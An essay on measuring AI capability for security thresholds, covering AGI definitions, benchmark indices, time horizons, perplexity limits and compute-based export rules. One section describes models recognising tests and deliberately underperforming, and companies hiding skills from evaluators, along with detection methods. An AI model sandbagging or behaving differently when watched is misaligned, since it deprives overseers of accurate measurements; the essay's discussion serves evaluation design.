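Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Anyone who watched a nuclear test could see that the bomb worked, and it soon changed world politics. They expect no such clear demonstration or rapid effect from AGI, because they think abilities improve gradually, no particular level has special significance, and the large economic effects take decades to arrive. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers no reason to act.

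The essay also criticizes each way of defining the term. OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", depends on the state of the world as well as on the system. For example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so it might not be clear until years after the model's release whether it meets the definition. Definitions based on humanlike understanding depend on inner workings that are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to train for the tests, which doesn't necessarily make a model useful.

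A threshold doesn't need a natural boundary, however. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour works because drivers and police can read the same number and danger rises with speed, even though nothing special happens at 66. A security rule could set a threshold on a smooth scale without using the term AGI, as long as higher-scoring models would do more harm if stolen.

The claim about slow effects is harder to answer, and the evidence on adoption mostly supports it for whole economies. It fits AI research less well, because a small team can start using a new model within days. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI able to improve itself might bring sudden changes, and they want early warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement. Their argument therefore supports measuring AI's ability to improve itself,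 rather than AGI.

They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. They are fairly calm about capable AI because its owners can supervise it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a stolen model, because the thief decides how much power to give it.

Even companies with a lot of money at stake have given up on the term AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, by natlikethat, the two companies have replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which is unrelated to ability but which neither side can dispute.

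### Attempts at a precise definition

"Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt at a precise definition. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, they separated depth (how well a system performs a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can perform). They graded depth against skilled adults. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median, an "expert" one reaches the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%. To count as general, a system has to reach a level across a wide range of non-physical tasks. These levels gave regulators several possible thresholds instead of one, but Morris and colleagues didn't supply a test for placing a model on the scale.

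In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Their tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading psychological model of human intelligence, which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory. They give ten abilities equal weight and add up the results, so that 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja, who worked on the definition, described AI as already halfway to AGI in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025).

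Another comparison of definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), rates this approach highly for its precise reference group and for building on a century of test design. It also confirms that the 2025 systems do not meet the definition, because a model must match people across the whole profile and these systems were very poor at storing long-term memories. But the definition leaves unclear whether a model only has to answer when prompted or must also be able to act on its own.

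Adding up the ten scores treats a strength in one ability as making up for a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against this, on the grounds that a person with a severe deficit in one area usually has trouble functioning. It calculates the overall score with a generalized mean, where *x* is the score for each ability and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

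overall score = (average of *x*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

If a model scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on memory, its overall score is 82% with *p* = 1, the ordinary average, and 50% with *p* = −1. Whether the model sounds close to AGI therefore depends on the choice of *p*.

For a security threshold, the ordinary average is probably the better of the two measures, because a state that stole a highly capable model with poor memory could compensate with a database and a human supervisor. Even the average may understate the danger, since a model that was excellent at AI research and useless at everything else would score badly on either measure.

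### One model, two verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as near-human-level depends heavily on the definition. It can reasonably be called "competent" in the 2023 sense. The older GPT-5.5 already matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons, so a stronger model should equal the median professional on most office tasks of that kind.

GPT-6 Astra does not meet OpenAI's 2018 definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires a highly autonomous system. It completes only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

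The two verdicts differ mainly because the first is about a system that is given a clear brief and the files it needs, while the second is about a system working without that help. A government should give some weight to the first if it is worried about what another state's engineers could do with the model, since those engineers can write briefs, but should prefer the second if it is worried about a model replacing whole workforces.

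Hendrycks's definition could give yet another answer, because GPT-6 Astra would score 90% under it if it had full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory. An official who looked only at that score would call it a near-AGI model, but one who looked only at its freelance results would not. Both could be right under a rule that refers to "near-AGI" models without naming a test.

### Benchmark indices

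A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Understanding AI describes how scores rose on one of the best known, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93%. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

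Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). There were 37 of them when Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, described it. The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, that best fit all the results together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this puts every model on one scale even if no model has taken every benchmark. The formula also shows why a saturated benchmark is poor at separating strong models. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If ability then rises in equal steps, each equal to one divided by the slope, the score rises to 73%,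 88%, 95% and 98%. The first step adds 23 points but the last adds only three, and marking errors can easily hide a gain that small.

The ECI scale has no natural zero, so scores are set relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed at 130, and GPT-5, fixed at 150. In data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index. The current pace of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models not trained to do this improved by only six points a year. Epoch's trend line reaches about 169 in early December.

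These scores are less exact than they look. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which covers more than five months of progress at the usual pace. If a government had set a threshold of 160, four models in the September data would have crossed it, but the intervals for all four extended below 160. Three other models scored under 160 with intervals that extended above it, so companies on either side of the threshold could reasonably have appealed.

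A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses for each answer. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more, scored 161.7. Someone who stole the model and had enough chips could do the same, so a rule should use the higher score.

An index also measures only what its tests cover, and most tests have answers that are easy to check. The two leading models fell short when Hong tried them on Epoch's own work. A given number of points does not correspond to a fixed amount of money or military strength. Ten points might represent a small improvement in office work and a large one in hacking, or the reverse.

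Finally, a company can build its own version, as Anthropic did by extending Epoch's method with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Notes on Epoch AI point out that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two sets of tests. A regulator would therefore need a single tester to score every company's models.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon has the advantage of a unit that anyone can understand. Testers first record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then have a model try the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results, which one can write as:

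chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 0.86, the model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of eight hours or less. A rule therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the task length.

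METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. If this continued, a model that can finish month-long tasks would follow about seven months after one that can finish week-long tasks.

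The week measures how difficult a task is. It doesn't mean that a model works unsupervised for a week, or that it can do whatever an employee does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the organization has limited capacity and may skip some releases, which would be a problem if the law depended on its results.

Saturation affects this measure too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described an enlarged set of tasks as already nearly saturated, and the November update had to add much longer ones. Long tasks are expensive to time because skilled people must spend weeks on them, and they leave more room for error. In a note on the earlier tasks, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A measured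 horizon of 40 hours could therefore mean a true horizon of 16 to 40 hours, a range equal to almost five months of progress at the current pace.

A larger concern is that results on tidy tasks may not carry over to messy ones. METR's new tests include work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

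*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a year and a half of progress. The comparison is rough because Naam used estimated rather than measured horizons and the companies count different kinds of task. But even an error half as large on a logarithmic scale would shift the estimated date of crossing a threshold by nine months.

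### How much AI speeds up AI research

If an automated researcher is the most damaging model to lose, the most relevant measurement is how much a given model speeds up research. METR tried to measure this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), an experiment that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

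Random assignment rules out the possibility that better engineers chose the better model. But this was a pilot with only one task, which was unusually suitable because every improvement could be measured with a clock. It also compared two models with each other, so the total benefit over working without AI is unknown. If work of this kind took up 40% of a project and nothing else changed, the whole project would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

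METR (2026) also measures research ability in dollars. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Suppose $1,000 spent on agents makes a program 5% faster, while $1,000 spent on engineers makes it 2% faster. If both make it 8% faster for $10,000, and the engineers do better with any larger budget, the expenditure horizon is $10,000. Unlike a time horizon, this measure accounts for cost. But it works only for problems where progress can be measured as a number, and it captures little of an agent's ability to choose which problem to work on.

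A third approach measures a company's overall progress. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This figure is the most relevant to setting a threshold, but also the hardest to interpret. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it later.

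A steeper line on a capability index isn't enough to tell whether better AI assistants or a better training method caused it, so AI may still have helped Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. To settle the matter, outsiders would need company records of how staff spend their time, which ideas came from models, and how much computing each experiment used.

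### The proposal to measure perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no test questions at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts. The usual measure of this is perplexity. A tester shows the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next:

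log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss, after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and lower values are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

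He suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders appealed more broadly for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. These limits are meant to slow development, but a government could also use them to decide which models need protection from theft.

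OpenAI's data suggest that such a limit would soon apply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets out. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining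 alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior.

The first problem is severe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but very different abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies other such pairs in OpenAI's graph. The table shows how far apart the paired models are on a capability index.

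| Models with similar pretraining loss | Capability scores | Difference | Whose index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 127 and 142.5 | 15.5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 127 and 149 | 22 | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126 and 153 | 27 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 138 and 159 | 21 | Epoch AI |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost alike, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. It might also have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, a stronger model, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index.

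Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective, might have legitimate reasons. OpenAI also measured its models on its own code, which other companies don't have. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared dataset to solve this.

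They support a limit on perplexity anyway, as part of a larger set of rules. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. These methods could leak, or a spy could steal them, and a rival that ignored the limit could then advance very quickly. This matters for a security threshold because a company might hold valuable methods even though none of its models had crossed it.

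Perplexity does have one advantage over test scores for guarding weights. A model fresh from pretraining may do poorly on tests because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length, but a thief could steal the weights at that point and do the remaining training. Since perplexity helps predict how strong the finished model will be, a company that tracks it could tighten security months before the test scores rise.

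### Why a model may score too low

Companies usually want high scores, so a developer may cheat by training on the test questions or on close copies of them. Testers respond by keeping tasks secret. METR, for example, has published only about 15% of its earlier set. When METR excluded those published tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, although METR thought the model's high scores on them were legitimate.

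A company usually wants its model to score well, but it may prefer a low score if crossing a security threshold brings expensive protection or government attention. It could leave a skill out of the version it submits for testing and add it afterward, or submit a model that refuses difficult requests. Few existing benchmarks have had to resist this kind of cheating, because until recently nobody had much reason to try it.

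Weak elicitation can produce the same result without any dishonesty. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and testers may fail to do this if they give it poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan note in AI Snake Oil that language models are mediocre at chess, but one with internet access and permission to run code could download a chess program and beat anyone. A tester who tried only the bare model would miss this. Someone who stole the model would have months to find the best tools, and could train away any refusals. A fair test for a security rule should therefore measure the model's best performance, with good software, plenty of computing power and some extra training.

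Models may also recognize that they are being tested, because evaluations often contain clues such as a very tidy folder of files, an oddly neat problem, or people who never reply. A model that does may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose. If training rewards a model for appearing harmless, it may learn to hold back whenever a task resembles a test of dangerous ability, even if its developers didn't intend this.

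Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, and compare its test results with its performance in real work. They can also train it briefly on the task. A model that already has a skill but isn't showing it will often improve after a few examples, whereas one that lacks the skill needs much more practice. Larsen and colleagues recommend a similar check for models whose developers may have disguised their perplexity. None of these methods is certain to work, and the test itself may be poor, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than a high score is that it has one.

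### Which measure could support a rule

Research speed-up comes closest to the advantage that worried Aschenbrenner most. It measures what a thief could do with the model, and it doesn't depend on how fast an economy adopts AI. The tests of paid work are closer to the economic half of the 2024 argument, and none of these measures directly covers the military half. Research speed-up would still make a poor first trigger, because an experiment like METR's takes weeks to organize, and a company-wide estimate depends on private records and on staff and chips that a thief wouldn't get.

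A benchmark index is less directly tied to the harm but easier to use in a rule. It scores every developer's models on one scale, costs little to update, and can replace saturated tests without restarting the index. An independent organization would have to run it, with secret tasks and access to models before release. Time horizon is easier to explain to a legislature, but its estimates become more uncertain just as models reach the task lengths that matter, and each new set of tasks costs more than the last.

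These measures work better in sequence than as alternatives. A company could track perplexity during training, to give itself time to prepare its defenses, and then have the finished model scored on an index. Only models near the top of the index would go on to the slower research trials. Kaplan similarly proposes that developers track loss along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and its effect on AI research.

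A high index score justifies tighter security and a closer examination, even if it is off by several months, because a company can relax security later if the research trials show little effect. Before taking control of a company, a government would need to show that the model speeds up real research by a large factor, but METR's pilot has so far tested only one task.

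## Using training compute, model size and rank as stand-ins

A company can test a model's performance only after training it, and by then a spy may already have copied the weights. The test can also understate the model's performance, either by accident or because the company wanted a low score. Lawmakers have therefore mostly preferred measures that a developer knows without testing the model, usually training compute. In October 2026 China proposed two more criteria, the number of parameters (individual weights) and a place among the world's ten best models.

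Training compute suits a legal rule because developers have to plan it. They decide how many chips to reserve and for how long, so they know months ahead whether a model will cross the threshold. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need a data center full of chips and a lot of electricity.

### Counting the operations

One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

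compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $140 million in either case.

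The other way starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. An auditor who has the chip records and the model's specifications can estimate training compute from each and check whether the two estimates agree.

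The second formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small share of their parameters. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, though a thief would still have to copy the whole model.

### The figure of 10²⁶ in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American law in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about any model they trained with more compute than that, including who held the weights and how the company protected them. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so it was meant for the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

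The order gave its reason in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which had to pose "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The definition's three examples were all hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and escape from human control, although the mention of economic security could have supported a general-capability threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold.

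By then, the Commerce Department had used the same figure in a much stronger rule. Its AI Diffusion Rule (formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion), published in January 2025, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the export control list as entry 4E091. Companies would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with easier terms for those based in the United States and 18 close allies. The entry didn't cover published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being.

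The department gave broader reasons for the AI Diffusion Rule than those in the executive order. It was concerned about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses in general, and mass surveillance. The White House called its fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. National advantage was part of the case for the rule, though the department never claimed that economic value alone would justify controlling a model.

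The rule didn't last long enough for anyone to learn whether the number was a good one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected to burdening American companies and treating friendly countries as second-tier partners, but not to the use of training compute. When the Commerce Department again restricted AI models in June 2026, it targeted particular Anthropic models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to treat access to a model as an export.

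California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the executive order's threshold, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It specifies that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the executive order did not. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights.

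SB 53's stated reason for regulating frontier models is "catastrophic risk", the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model has to contribute in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A model that was very valuable to a rival economy but did none of these things would pose no catastrophic risk under the law. It would still count as a frontier model if it exceeded the compute threshold, which applies regardless of what a model can do.

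### China's draft of October 2026

China's proposal comes closer to a general-capability threshold than any of the American rules. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) lists 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. CSET explains that China bans all exports of prohibited technologies and reviews exports of restricted ones.

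The draft restricts the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives them as follows:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" is also restricted, whatever its size, and one trained on the more sensitive "core data" is prohibited.

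The draft has separate performance tests for AI agents. One covers agents that can split a job into at least 20 steps and succeed at 90% or more of them. This test is less demanding than it may look, because an agent that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish only about 12% of its 20-step jobs if a single failure ruined the job. The draft's threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 accelerator chips.

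Exemptions greatly weaken the draft. It doesn't cover technology that is already public through open release or an academic paper. A company would need a license to publish a restricted model, but *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the ministry would grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the company applied. The draft treats installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers as an export, but not selling access to it through an app, a website or a programming interface, so foreigners could still use Chinese models and collect the models' answers.

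Among the models that Rong discusses, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the restriction would apply to it in full. The exemption for public technology would cover the published versions of the other three. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27, according to People's Daily's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026), almost three months before the draft appeared.

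The ministries took comments until November 15 and had not published a final version by early December. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. The registration requirement has not stopped open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22. In November, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) called the world's largest open model by parameter count.

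### The reason given and the reason the tests suggest

The Chinese government's official explanation is about hazards. The commerce ministry pointed to AI that writes and mutates malicious code, which terrorists or other hostile groups might use against power grids or military systems. It said its aims were "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

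But the draft has separate entries for malicious code, which it prohibits, and AI tools for finding software flaws, which it restricts. The three tests for large models don't mention any dangerous skill. A model that was excellent at accounting and chip design but very bad at hacking would be restricted if it had 2 trillion parameters or ranked ninth in the world.

The rest of the catalogue also suggests that China wants to protect an industrial lead. The draft covers methods for making solar cells, which would not help a terrorist, and CSET saw the addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing "the outflow of core technologies". Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese company with an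 AI agent that nobody had suggested was a weapon. Manus moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026.

China has therefore drafted something close to a general-capability threshold, but has given mostly hazard-based reasons for it. The draft controls only what Chinese companies choose to send abroad and doesn't require them to guard their weights against theft. It also gives them an automatic license to publish their models, which would defeat the purpose if the government mainly wanted to keep its best models from rivals. The most likely explanation is that the government values worldwide use of Chinese models more than secrecy, but wants a veto over private sales to foreigners.

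### Models that one test catches and another misses

The compute and size tests can give very different results for the same model. The table estimates training compute for four hypothetical models, using six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, dense | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Compute and size |
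| Very large, mixture of experts | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Size only |
| Medium, dense | 400 billion | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Compute only |
| Large, mixture of experts | 1.6 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Neither |

Training the mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters takes only 9% of the threshold compute. Because only 50 billion of its parameters are active, its developer would have to train it on 333 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Chinese companies are short of the best chips and have good reason to build such models, so a rule based only on compute might miss most of their strongest models. This may be why the ministries added a size test.

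But size alone is a poor guide to ability. In January 2021 Google described Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of parameters and is far more capable. A size test may catch a weak old model and miss a highly capable new one with 1.9 trillion parameters. The test's main advantages are that anyone with the model file can count the parameters and that the count doesn't depend on the company's training records.

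The rank test could catch the model in the last row. Another advantage is that a model drops out of the top ten as better ones appear, so its restriction ends when it no longer gives anyone much of a lead. A threshold based on compute or size keeps restricting an old model. Under China's draft, meeting one test is enough, so a closed model with 2 trillion parameters would stay restricted even after it had fallen to hundredth place.

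Rank is an unreliable stand-in because it depends on the choice of leaderboard and on what other companies release. A model could fall from ninth to eleventh while its developer was waiting for a license. A company might also fill several places with versions of the same model. Worse, a model that nobody outside the company has tested has no rank. An automated researcher that its developer kept secret would be the model most worth stealing, and only the compute or size test could identify it.

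### Better methods, longer thinking and copied answers

The most common objection to a compute threshold is that the same compute produces a more capable model every year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months after 2023, as it had before, a developer in October 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 4.4 × 10²⁴. At that rate, the mixture-of-experts models in the table, which used less than a tenth of the threshold compute, would match 2023 models trained with twice the threshold. The rate is an average over many years and may not hold for every skill, but even half that pace would cut the compute needed almost fivefold in three years.

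DeepSeek has shown that a strong model can be trained with far less compute than the threshold. Its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. In January 2025 the company used V3 to build R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and coding tests. None of the American rules would have applied to a model trained with so little compute.

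Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so lawmakers should not expect a fixed number to identify the dangerous models. Newsom raised a similar concern that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, saying that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He still signed SB 53 a year later, which used the same figure of 10²⁶ but imposed much lighter duties.

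Another objection is that ability increasingly comes from compute spent after pretraining. Suppose the developer of the model with 50 billion active parameters trains it further by having it write 100 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems. Writing them takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and training on them takes another six, for a total of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the original training compute. SB 53 counts this compute, but a rule that counted only pretraining would miss it.

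Thresholds based on training compute leave out the compute used when a model runs. Two models with the same training compute would fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one improved far more with extra thinking time.

Distillation creates another gap, because the student model benefits from compute used to train someone else's model. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival distills it to reach similar ability with a quarter of the compute. The rival's model uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. Regulators can close part of this gap by counting the compute used to generate training data, as the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do for its own threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But a company that used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from a competitor's model is unlikely to report doing so.

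Finally, a developer can avoid the rule by training just below its compute threshold. Using 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ would make almost no difference to the finished model.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not using it alone to decide what a developer must do. On this view, the threshold only has to be easy to apply and catch most of the models that matter. It spares universities and small companies a burden, since few of them could spend $140 million on one training run, and leaves testers with a short list of models to examine.

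How well a compute threshold works depends on its purpose. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can help with a biological weapon and also puts its country six months ahead. A year later, better methods let another developer build an equally capable model with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model can help just as much with the weapon, so a rule meant to catch hazardous models has failed if it misses this one. But a rule meant to protect a national lead loses very little by missing it, because the best models have improved and this one no longer puts anyone ahead.

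Compute therefore seems better suited to a general-capability threshold than to a hazard threshold, although American lawmakers have mostly used it for hazards. The largest training runs usually produce the leading models, and a rival would gain a lead by stealing one. The argument is weaker if a model's value lies in the work it can do rather than in its lead, because it can still do that work after better models appear. It also fails if a company's secret methods let it lead with much less compute. Such a company would have the most to lose from theft and might never cross the threshold.

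A filter can also fail by catching too much. At 40% of peak speed, a data center with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, such as the one at New Carlisle, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. That amount of compute no longer distinguishes the leading developers' exceptional models from their ordinary ones.

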